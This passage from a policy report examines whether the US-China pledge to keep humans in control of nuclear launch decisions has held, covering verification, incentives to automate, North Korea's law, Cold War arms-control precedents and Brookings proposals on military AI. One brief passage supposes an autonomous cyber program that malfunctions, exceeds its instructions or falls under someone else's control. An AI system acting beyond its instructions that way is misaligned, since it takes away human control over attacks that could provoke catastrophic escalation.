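One successful example doesn't show how often such taboos form. Price and Tannenwald admit that they didn't study the taboos that never formed, and remark that the armies of the First World War would have gained a great deal from a taboo on machine guns. The gas ban also had advantages that human control lacks. Soldiers had seen what gas did, and the chemical industry, seeking tariffs and military budgets, exaggerated the danger and frightened the public into supporting a ban. Even then, Britain, France and the Soviet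 Union reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first, so the protocol began as a bargain not to be the first to use it.

A stigma would not necessarily attach to the most dangerous practice, either. Tannenwald describes "permissive" effects, in which horror at one weapon draws attention away from others that do similar harm. If people come to see letting a machine launch missiles as the unforgivable act, using software whose advice persuades a president to launch them may look acceptable by comparison. The Hague delegates banned gas in shells, but Germany released it from canisters instead. The Lima statement leaves a similar gap because it does not define "decision".

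## Has the commitment held, and what would test it?

A promise of human control has held if nobody has built a machine that breaks it, if later governments have renewed it, or if a government has kept it despite a strong reason to break it. In the two years since the Lima statement, no automatic launch system has come to light, and the Trump administration has repeated the American pledge. But no nuclear power is known to have badly wanted automatic launch during that time and turned it down.

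### No machine that anyone knows of

The closest thing to contrary evidence is Viktor Khalin's claim that Russia's upgraded command system has an "automatic" mode, which Podvig says dates from the 1980s. If both are right, Russia had this mode long before anyone promised human control, and still has it. Its pledge of a "decisive role" for human judgement would then depend on Russia keeping that mode switched off.

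Outsiders would probably not notice if a state let a system launch nuclear weapons without human approval. Satellites can photograph new missile silos and submarines under construction, but the difference between a system that waits for an officer's approval and one that launches by itself might be a few lines of code, or an instruction in a manual for the crew to leave a key turned. Soviet engineers could have removed the officers from Perimeter mainly by connecting the detectors to the command rockets, and satellites could not have detected the change.

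States also differ in how much they publish about their nuclear command systems. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, surveyed AI use in the Chinese, Indian and American nuclear forces. She found that China and India have released little official information on these systems, while the United States has historically released a great deal (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks*, 2026).

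This affects how reassuring the lack of reports should be. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has secretly automated its launch decision. If the secret would have an 80% chance of leaking within two years, two years without a leak would lower the estimate to about 1%. If it would have only a 20% chance, the estimate would fall only to about 4%. These figures are invented, but the United States is closer to the first case, and China and North Korea are closer to the second.

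### Could a government prove it?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) lists the difficulty of verification as one of five principles for using AI in nuclear forces. Letting a rival read the launch software would be the most direct check, but also the one governments are least likely to allow.

A state could instead hand over a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. An inspector who returned a year later could check that the fingerprint still matched without reading the program. But that would show only whether the program had changed, and the original might already have been able to launch weapons by itself. The inspector would also have to trust the computer's report of which program it was running.

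Hardware is easier to inspect than software. A launch circuit could include two switches that are too far apart for one person to reach at once and that no computer is wired to close. An inspector could examine the switches without seeing any code. The inspection would confirm human control only at the sites visited, and only until somebody rewired the circuit. Russia would also have to give up the radio link that lets Perimeter launch silo missiles without their crews.

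The most reliable check may be on where a state stores its warheads rather than on human control itself. If the warheads are kept away from the missiles and take several hours to mount, no program can launch a nuclear strike in minutes, and a rival can watch the roads between the storage sites and the missiles. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* lists lower readiness among the measures that nuclear diplomacy has already produced, along with hotlines and advance notice of missile launches and major exercises. But submarines on patrol have to carry their warheads, and a state that fears a surprise attack would be the least willing to store its own separately.

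Even modest inspections are politically difficult. In October 2026 CNN reported that China had proposed visits between Chinese and American nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Inspecting command software would probably be at least as difficult, because it is at least as sensitive as a laboratory.

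Some proposals therefore require much less than proof. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a continuing exchange in which each side explains how it identifies and reduces a particular risk, without negotiating anything. Perry World House considers AI's commercial origins an advantage because some standards and testing practices are already public, so governments can refer to them in an agreement. Public tests could help establish whether a warning program is accurate, but not whether an officer still has to approve a launch.

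### What Trump and Xi said in 2026

The day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they could reaffirm the Lima statement and perhaps go further. The accounts of the meeting that this report describes don't mention them doing so.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In Washington, "strategic stability" often means reducing risks between rivals. Beijing also uses it to mean respecting China's core interests, above all on Taiwan, according to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (2026). Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" and received "a very positive response", but Davenport's *Trump Claims to Discuss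 Arms Control in China* (2026) noted that Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement.

The leaders also discussed AI in Beijing. China announced an AI dialogue but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The South China Morning Post (2026) listed AI and nuclear weapons among the many subjects on which the two sides had not reached agreement.

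Leaving the Lima statement out of the summit texts did not amount to withdrawing from it. That same month, the Trump administration promised the NPT review conference that a human would stay in the loop "in all cases", and leaders tend to use summit texts for new business. But Trump did miss a chance to commit himself to Biden's understanding with Xi.

Xi's autumn visit to Washington went ahead, beginning on 24 September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that he said in his opening remarks that the two countries should ensure "that the development of AI is always under human control". This echoes the Lima statement, but it concerns control over the development of AI rather than over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A launch computer that did exactly what its programmers intended could count as AI under human control, even if no person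 made the decision to fire.

The two governments agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, in China's readout, Xi also spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI. None of these reports mentions the decision to use nuclear weapons. The channel could still matter in a nuclear crisis, since one side could use it to ask whether the other's software had malfunctioned.

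The clearest sign of renewal came after the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is a major military operation.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement, including conventional attacks. But it may require less of the human, because someone can be "involved" without being in control. The account also comes from one American official in a television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima statement in 2024. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

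### The wider record

In the week of 5 October, officials from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT met in New York without publicity. According to the Arms Control Association, none of the five governments has described what they discussed. In April, France, the current chair, had proposed topics including "measures to reduce strategic risks", a halt to producing material for nuclear weapons, and the nuclear test ban treaty. France did not name AI, although it could fall under strategic risks. The meeting therefore provides no evidence for or against continued human control.

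At talks on military AI in Geneva this year, many participants said that humans must decide on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures on military AI. Russia had taken a similar position on definitions at the UN in 2025.

The Biden administration also sponsored a broader political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The Trump administration has not rescinded it but seems to be paying it little attention, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US defence department. By contrast, the Trump administration has repeated the commitment to human control over nuclear launch in its own documents.

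In July 2024 China broke off talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, yet it agreed to the Lima statement four months later. The statement created no meetings that China could cancel in protest, which makes it durable but also means that neither government has to do anything to maintain it.

### How much more useful could automation become?

The commitment would face a stronger test if automating launch decisions became more useful. If a state with vulnerable nuclear forces still kept humans in control, or a state with secure forces automated, that would count against the explanation that states have kept humans in control because automation is of little use to them.

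The table shows the secure state from the earlier example, but with its weapons or its command system more vulnerable. As before, the chance of retaliation is the product of the first two figures. The machine waits for nuclear explosions and then sends the order without fail.

| | Weapons survive | Order gets through | Retaliation without the machine | Retaliation with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure state | 99% | 97% | 96% | 99% |
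| Submarines become easy to find | 50% | 97% | 49% | 50% |
| Leaders and links become easy to hit | 99% | 60% | 59% | 99% |
| Both | 50% | 60% | 30% | 50% |

The machine adds 40 percentage points when the leaders and links are in danger but hardly anything when only the submarines are in danger. A state that fears for its weapons has more reason to build extra ones, hide them better or launch on warning. People can also launch on warning if they have time to decide.

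### Accurate missiles, submarine hunting and the Golden Dome

Accurate missiles can threaten both command bunkers and weapons. Fear of a decapitation strike has already led Russia to spend heavily on Object 1335, the command bunker in the Urals. If Russia keeps officers there and relies on thicker rock and more cable, that fits the view that automation adds little, because the bunker provides most of what a machine would. If Russia ran the system in automatic mode in peacetime, that would suggest that even a state with bunkers, submarines and officers sees a large benefit in automation.

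Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to reliably locate submerged submarines could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the credibility of second-strike forces separately from AI inside command systems. No navy is publicly known to be able to track all of a rival's missile submarines, so this pressure is still mostly a forecast.

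If submarines became easier to find, Britain would be affected most, because it relies on one submarine at sea. But it would gain little from an automatic launch system that waited for explosions, and a torpedo attack on the submarine would not set off a missile warning either. If Britain kept its handwritten letters, its restraint would still be consistent with the explanation that automation is of little use to it. Buying more submarines would also be consistent with that explanation, but building an automatic system that did almost nothing to solve the problem would not.

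The Golden Dome, which Trump announced in January 2025, is a planned American defence against missiles and air attack. Rivals worry that it could stop the few missiles they would have left after an American first strike. In an invented example, a state has 600 warheads, an attack destroys 90% of them, and the defence stops 80% of the rest, so 12 get through. If the state fires all 600 before the attack lands, 120 get through. A defence would have to be very good to stop 80%.

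A machine that sends the launch order after the first explosions cannot raise the figure above 12. The Golden Dome therefore gives rivals a reason to build more missiles, use decoys or fire early. It makes automatic launch attractive mainly if firing early leaves people too little time to decide. Chatham House says the project threatens to fuel an arms race. The project is still under development, and rivals can respond with more missiles before they need to consider automatic launch. If they do, the low usefulness of automatic launch explains their restraint well. If one of them automated launch while it still had those alternatives, that explanation would be in doubt.

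### China's silos and launch on warning

The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. It also judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. China does not publish such figures. In its November 2025 white paper, China neither acknowledged nor explained the build-up, according to the Arms Control Association, although it accused the United States of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense on purpose".

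China's build-up both reduces and increases the value of automation. More warheads make it more likely that some would survive an attack, so China has less need to launch quickly. But an enemy knows exactly where the silos are, so China can best protect the missiles inside by launching them before an attack arrives. China says it is improving its early warning and its command and control. The Pentagon has said for several years that China is working towards what it calls an "early warning counterstrike", which is close to launch on warning.

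Launching on warning would not break the Lima statement if Xi or a successor gave the order. A missile from the United States takes around half an hour to reach China, which is probably enough time for a leader to decide if he is awake and near a secure telephone. A missile from a submarine in the western Pacific could leave much less time. China would then have to choose between accepting some losses, giving generals launch authority in advance and letting a machine decide.

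A Chinese leader who distrusts his generals might find automated launch the least bad of these options, so China's choice would be a useful test of the low-usefulness explanation. If China automated launch after moving to launch on warning, restraint would have ended when automation became useful, as that explanation predicts. If China accepted losses even though its planners thought a machine would work, the choice would need another explanation. There is no public evidence that China has reached that point.

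### Limited nuclear options and the end of New START

The Pentagon is planning new guidance on nuclear use that would put more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said in August that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options" in regional crises where American survival is not at stake.

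Such threats are hard to believe, and automatic launch might make them more credible. But limited options exist so that a president can choose a small, proportionate response and then stop. A machine that fires when an enemy crosses a line takes away that choice. The policy therefore probably gives Washington more reason to want faster advice and better communications in the field than to want automatic launch.

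The same review would place less weight on destroying enemy nuclear forces, according to an NBC News report cited by the Arms Control Association. That could reassure Beijing that its silos are safer, making automation less valuable to it. The Golden Dome could have the opposite effect, since shooting down enemy missiles is another way to limit the damage they do.

If the final guidance repeats the promise of a human in the loop, that will be weak evidence about whether automating launch decisions is useful, because the United States never had much use for it. An announcement that some limited strikes would be automatic would be strong evidence against the view that automation has little use, because the best-protected nuclear power would have found a benefit that seemed not to exist.

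The end of New START on 5 February 2026 puts weaker pressure on the commitment. The treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces to 1,550 deployed warheads each, but had no rule on who or what could order a launch. Without it, each country can add warheads and is less certain about the other's plans. Some of that uncertainty began before the treaty ended, because Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023.

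When both sides add warheads, each has more reason to fear a first strike but also more weapons left to retaliate with. Countries that respond by adding missiles and keeping human control are doing what the low-usefulness explanation predicts. A new treaty that included human control would be encouraging, but the Trump administration's ideas for one remain unclear. In April, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency and risk reduction, but diplomats told Davenport they could not confirm that a written proposal exists.

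### What North Korea's law says

North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. Article 3 gives "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons to the head of state, Kim Jong Un, with a command body to assist him. It also provides, in the state news agency's translation, that if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, a nuclear strike against the enemy, including its command, "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

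The law does not mention computers, sensors or AI, or say who would carry out the strike. "Automatically" could mean that a machine launches the missiles, or equally that officers have standing orders to launch without asking permission, which would be predelegation. A 2013 North Korean law allowed nuclear use only on the supreme commander's final order, so the new article is probably meant for cases where he can no longer give one.

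Standing orders are the more likely meaning. North Korea keeps most of its missiles on mobile launchers, and crews have to drive the launchers out of shelters and raise the missiles before firing. In April 2024 state media described a drill in which units practised switching to a nuclear counterattack after a national alarm. A machine may have sent the alarm, but crews would still have had to move the launchers and raise the missiles.

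The more worrying part of the North Korean law is its trigger. Perimeter's officers could act only after nuclear explosions and a lost connection to the leadership. The North Korean law requires only that an attack has put the command system "in danger". It does not limit this to nuclear attacks, so a conventional missile that hit a headquarters might be enough. South Korea has said it would strike the North's leaders in retaliation for a nuclear attack, which gives Kim a reason to want this threat.

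If North Korea later built a machine to carry out the article, that would support the low-usefulness explanation, because the state with the greatest need for automation would have been the one to adopt it. If North Korea had a workable machine and still chose to rely on officers, that would count against the explanation. Choosing officers now is much weaker evidence, since North Korea may lack the sensors such a machine would need.

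### A rival's machine and a better one

The United States would gain nothing by copying a Russian machine that retaliated only after nuclear explosions on Russian territory. American submarines would survive just as well as before, and the United States would have one more reason not to attack Russia. Lowther's argument that Russian or Chinese automation might force the United States to follow therefore does not apply to this kind of machine.

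A Russian machine that launched on warning would be more dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war. A hotline or advance notice of missile tests might prevent that alarm, but an American machine would not. If usefulness decides what states build, secure states will therefore not copy a rival's machine. If the United States built a dead hand in answer to a Russian one, that would suggest that prestige or a fear of falling behind can outweigh usefulness.

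A mild version of this test has already begun. Danwatch and its partners published their investigation of Russia's upgrade in September, and Washington has shown no public sign of wanting its own version in the two months since, though that is a short time. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast discussion, argues that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. American planners would be expected to share that view if they base their choice on usefulness.

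More reliable AI would help show whether secure states hold back from machine launch because of the risk or because the benefit is small. If American or British officials mainly fear error, their interest should grow as programs improve. If they see little benefit, they should stay indifferent. If they think machine launch is wrong, they should refuse even where the benefit is large.

AI has improved quickly since 2024, but no nuclear power has published an error rate for AI in missile warning, so it is hard to say how much this progress has increased the pressure to relax human control. Better AI could also find submarines and mobile launchers, which would make a state's weapons more vulnerable just as AI became more trustworthy.

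### Where the promise is weakest

North Korea is the most likely to automate its launch decisions, because it has not promised to keep them under human control and probably has the greatest need for automation. Israel has made no such promise either, but analysts of its undeclared arsenal generally believe it can launch nuclear missiles from submarines, so it has less to gain from automation.

Russia's promise is the vaguest of the seven, and Russia may already have an automatic launch mode. China's promise is narrow and hard to check, and a shift towards launch on warning would strain it more than any American policy now under discussion.

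Pakistan, the most interesting of the remaining states, endorsed the broad formula on critical actions in September 2024, although it has no ballistic-missile submarines. In May 2025, India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan during a several-day conflict, according to Perry World House. Kimball writes in Arms Control Today that India also attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

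This is the closest any state that made the commitment has come since Lima to a test in which keeping it would be a disadvantage. Nobody has reported that Pakistan automated its launch decision during or after the fighting, and it has continued to endorse human control. That is slight evidence against the idea that vulnerable states automate. But a few days of fighting was too little time to build an automated system, and Pakistan could protect its mobile missiles by dispersing them. Outsiders would probably not know if it had started building such a system since.

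### From weak tests to strong ones

1. **Another restatement.** Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Repeating the Lima sentence would make it a promise by two American administrations, but would cost neither side anything.
2. **A definition.** The five recognised nuclear powers could agree that "control" rules out a system that fires unless somebody cancels it. A refusal to define the word would suggest that a government wants to keep its options open.
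3. **Survival of a political rupture.** The United States might approve the arms package for Taiwan that Trump has been holding back, and China might cancel other talks in response. If both still affirmed human control, the promise would no longer depend on good relations.
4. **A visible sacrifice.** A state could let inspectors examine the switches in its launch circuits, or store some warheads away from its missiles. It would be giving up secrecy or speed to make its promise believable.
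5. **Restraint with a reliable machine.** A government could have a program that its own officers trusted more than themselves, and still require a person to order the launch. For a secure state this would show that fear of error was not the only obstacle, though low usefulness might still be enough to explain it.
6. **Restraint by a state that fears for its deterrent.** Its leaders would have to believe that an enemy could kill them, that their other ways of retaliating might fail, and that a machine would work. If they rejected it and their records later showed that they thought it wrong, low usefulness could not explain the choice.

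## What does this case show about restraint on more useful AI?

Nobody has shown that a nuclear power has broken its promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions. This record is weak evidence that governments would keep harder promises, such as limits on autonomous drones or targeting software, because governments choose which promises to make and usually choose ones they expect to keep.

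### Counting wrong notes

This is called a selection problem. By the 1990s several scholars had found that states nearly always obey their treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that punishment hardly matters. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts most of the finding but not the conclusion.

They imagine a school board member who suspects that orchestra rehearsals are a waste of money. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and 15 in a district that hasn't cut them. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

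To judge a treaty, we need to know how difficult the cooperation was. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

Suppose ten states would each own 1,000 autonomous drones if there were no agreement. If they all promise to own no more than 1,000 and keep the promise, compliance is 100%, but they still have 10,000 drones in total. If they instead promise to own no more than 500, and four of them cheat by keeping 1,000, compliance is only 60%, but the total falls to 7,000. The second agreement reduces the number of drones by 30% despite its lower compliance, while the first doesn't reduce it at all.

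The Lima statement is probably like the promise to stop at 1,000. Sullivan, who negotiated it, did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in arms control. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building. Its successor, signed in 1979, let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. By contrast, the naval treaty from the Washington conference of 1921–22 was very ambitious, and states broke it often. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%.

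One exception is the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40% without any system of penalties. Downs and colleagues are unsure how much of that cut the treaty caused, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway.

They also use a model of two countries that charge each other 100% tariffs to show why deeper agreements need stronger penalties. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two rounds of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the gain from cheating then outweighs the loss from retaliation. The Lima statement has no penalties, which hardly matters if neither side wants to break it. Without penalties, a limit on weapons that both sides want to have would be much harder to sustain.

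### Missiles on the seabed

In 1969 the priorities at the disarmament conference in Geneva included a complete ban on nuclear tests and an end to producing nuclear material for weapons, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–2*. But Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, asked the White House to let him propose a ban on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, because it was the only item that "appears to be negotiable" (*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*, 1969).

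The ban would not have stopped any current US military plans. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it anyway, because they might want such weapons one day and because the Soviet Union had more land for missiles. *Joint Talking Paper for SecDef and Chairman, JCS, for NSC Meeting* (Ware, 1969) sets out their objections. The Chiefs also opposed an inspection clause that Moscow had offered, partly because the United States had more seabed installations than any other country and did not want to reveal their purpose.

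The two governments agreed on a treaty that opened for signature in 1971. It bans nuclear weapons on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. It does not affect submarines, which can hide missiles at sea and also move them.

The ban appears to have lasted. In 1992 the Conference on Disarmament decided that the treaty needed no more review meetings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*. But in May 2026 the news outlet RBC-Ukraine described an investigation in which journalists using NATO intelligence reported that Russia had developed and tested Skif, a missile that can be launched from the seabed. The treaty would allow Russia to station Skif within 12 miles of its own coast, but not farther out. If the report is right, a promise that required almost no sacrifice in 1971 may have come to require a substantial one 55 years later, as the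 Joint Chiefs feared.

The seabed treaty did not lead to harder agreements. Its members promised to keep negotiating to prevent an arms race on the seabed, but they never agreed on a broader ban. Governments signed a nuclear test ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force, and they have no treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons. Both were priorities in 1969, and France listed both again in April 2026 when it suggested topics for the five recognised nuclear powers to discuss.

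### Weather as a weapon

From 1966 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Guhin's 1974 White House paper, *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, described the results as "limited and unquantifiable". He called the technique a "weapon of opportunity" because the right weather had to coincide with a useful target. The Department of Defense's *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity* described even the most advanced methods, those for fog and rain, as minimal.

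Guhin compared a possible ban on all clearly hostile uses of the weather with a narrower one covering only widespread, long-term or especially severe effects, such as artificial earthquakes. Nobody knew how to produce most of these effects. The Joint Chiefs said that the narrower ban would not seriously damage the American military position. Guhin warned that critics could accuse Washington of giving up "everything except the things we know how to do".

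Washington began with the narrower version, and the 1977 convention has a similar threshold. It prohibits hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", according to FAS's *Environmental Modification Convention*. The US Senate approved it by 98 votes to 0. Nobody has publicly shown that a member broke it, and members have not extended it to small-scale rainmaking.

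Guhin thought the military case for hostile rainmaking was weak, but the Pentagon fought to keep it. We should expect armed forces to fight much harder for AI that helped them in their last war. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has a similar gap. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not range-finders and other military lasers that might blind someone by accident.

### What an easy promise can start

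Supporters of easy promises can accept all this and still think such promises are worthwhile. Officials who agree on one sentence have a reason to meet again. They may settle what its words mean, and they can extend the agreement later.

According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wants Britain, France and Russia to join the Lima statement, and China and the United States to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. CNAS (2026) similarly wanted Trump to reaffirm human control and then hand the details to experts.

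Perry World House argues more broadly that governments should use their AI talks as a basis for reducing nuclear risk. It doubts that treaties designed for two superpowers will work for three, and does not expect the disputes that could lead to nuclear war to be resolved soon. Domestic politics could also block a treaty before anyone signs it. But governments are worried about AI and are already discussing it, so nuclear diplomacy could "piggyback" on that momentum.

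Perry World House argues that an agreement on AI only has to keep up with how fast armed forces can absorb the technology, not how fast it changes. Absorption is much slower because armed forces have to change their training, doctrine and routines. This argument is more convincing for nuclear forces, where the Pentagon seems to be moving slowly, than for conventional ones, which already used AI to plan strikes on Iran.

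Making nuclear risk reduction depend on AI talks is also risky, because a dispute over computer chips could then stop both. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Chinese delegation turned the conversation from AI risks to American export controls.

### The Brookings proposals

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to extend the Lima statement. It has an American author, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese one, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes what each of them proposed.

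Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim could not easily tell an accidental attack from a deliberate one.

Jiang proposes red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants both countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same phrase to justify different amounts of automation. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which one side could use to explain that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

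Jiang's red line on nuclear use would change little, because it largely repeats the Lima statement. The rules on cyberattacks would require more restraint, because a cyber force gains speed by letting software act alone. But Jiang also worries that a defensive program could respond automatically to an intrusion and that the other side could mistake the response for an attack. A rule about who may start an attack would not clearly cover such a response.

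Agreeing on a shared definition may be difficult too. The American and Chinese experts in the dialogue wrote parallel glossaries of AI terms, but by late 2025 they had not finished a common one. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the Chinese side had begun to define meaningful human control, but the American terms did not include the phrase.

The hotline could also be too slow, because an automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes. China refused to answer American calls about its balloon over the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials won't talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

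Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's foreign ministry has one department for both AI and nuclear weapons, which could help it negotiate on them together. The US government spreads the work across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

### When an easy promise gets in the way

Critics worry that easy promises replace limits that would matter. The seabed treaty partly supports this worry. In *Talking Points for Discussion of Seabeds Treaty with Secretary Laird* (1969), Smith argued that the Geneva conference "needs evidence of success", or excluded countries might challenge it. He also wanted an achievement to show the United Nations while talks on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons remained unsettled. An easy treaty was useful to him partly because it would relieve pressure for harder ones.

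Something similar happened in 2025, when Britain, France and the United States voted against the UN resolution on nuclear command and restated their existing pledge. It is easier for a government to refuse a further commitment when it has already made one.

But an easy promise does harm only if a harder one was available. Smith chose the seabed because he saw nothing else he could negotiate, and a test ban would probably not have come sooner if he had chosen differently. In 2023 Sullivan suggested keeping a human in the loop for nuclear command and control as well as for decisions to use the weapons. After many months of work, he got China to agree only on the decisions to use them, and there is no sign that it would have accepted the rest.

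Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the current AI talks to produce agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American AI. Brookings objects that this treats a dialogue about risk as an arms control negotiation. Discussing risks and negotiating limits could conflict, because officials have a reason to admit less if they fear that an admission will lead to a limit.

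So far the talks have expanded without requiring much more of the participants. Lonergan notes that the AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 would not restrain AI development and that neither includes enforcement or verification. Critics would expect this result, though two years is a short time to judge by.

### What makes nuclear launch unusual

Four features make it easier to promise human control over nuclear launch than over most other military uses of AI.

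Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so few governments have to agree. Downs and colleagues suggest that demanding agreements often have few members because a small group can leave out states that would frequently want to cheat. The decision to use nuclear weapons is also a single identifiable act, which in the United States is an order from the president. A mistake could kill millions of people and bring retaliation on whoever made it, so even a selfish government wants to avoid one. And most nuclear powers have good substitutes for an automatic system, such as submarines and officers who can act after the leaders die.

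| Military use of AI | Few actors | One identifiable decision | Catastrophic error | Good substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for secure states |
| Starting a major war | Fairly few | Usually | Yes | Yes, leaders often have days |
| Cyberattack on nuclear command | Fairly few | Partly, since an intrusion can take months | Yes | Partly, since human hackers are slower |
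| Nuclear early warning | Yes | No, it runs constantly | Yes | Partly, since analysts may miss things |
| Targeting in conventional war | Many | No, thousands of decisions | Rarely | Few at the same speed |
| Autonomous drones | Many, including armed groups | No | Rarely | Few where jamming cuts radio links |

Starting a major war is the decision most like launching nuclear weapons, and no leader is known to want a computer to make it. The agreement Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, that a human should be involved in any major military operation, is therefore less impressive than it sounds. It may require leaders to give up almost as little as the Lima statement did.

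A cyberattack on nuclear command is similarly dangerous but has more military value, because it might stop an enemy from retaliating. It could also provoke the strike it was meant to prevent. North Korea's nuclear law, for example, calls for an immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Both sides therefore have a selfish reason to keep such attacks under human control, and Sisson and Jiang's rule would test restraint better than another statement about launch.

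Targeting and drones are much less like nuclear launch decisions. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing the strikes on Iran, according to AsiaOne. A government that gave up targeting software such as Maven would need far more staff or have to hit fewer targets.

An army would lose much less by keeping a human in charge of each strike than by giving up the software. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets a day and an officer spends ten minutes checking each one. That takes about 167 hours, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts, which a large army could easily supply. The army would be tempted to cut each check to one minute, which needs only two or three officers but might turn approval into a formality. Some targets would also move before anyone finished checking them.

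Requiring human approval would limit drones more than it limits nuclear weapons. If an enemy jams the radio link, nobody can approve the strike, so the drone either chooses its own target or fails. An army that insisted on approval and had half its links jammed would lose half its attacks. The other side could ignore the rule, and nobody watching the explosion could tell whether a person had chosen the target.

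A rule on useful equipment can still work if inspectors can see who breaks it. Downs and colleagues recount that for years tankers discharged far more oil at sea than international rules allowed. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, which inspectors could check in port. A ship without the right certificate could be detained at a cost of about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could also check for manual switches in a nuclear launch circuit. Drones are harder to inspect, because a drone with a working radio link can still run software that ignores the link.
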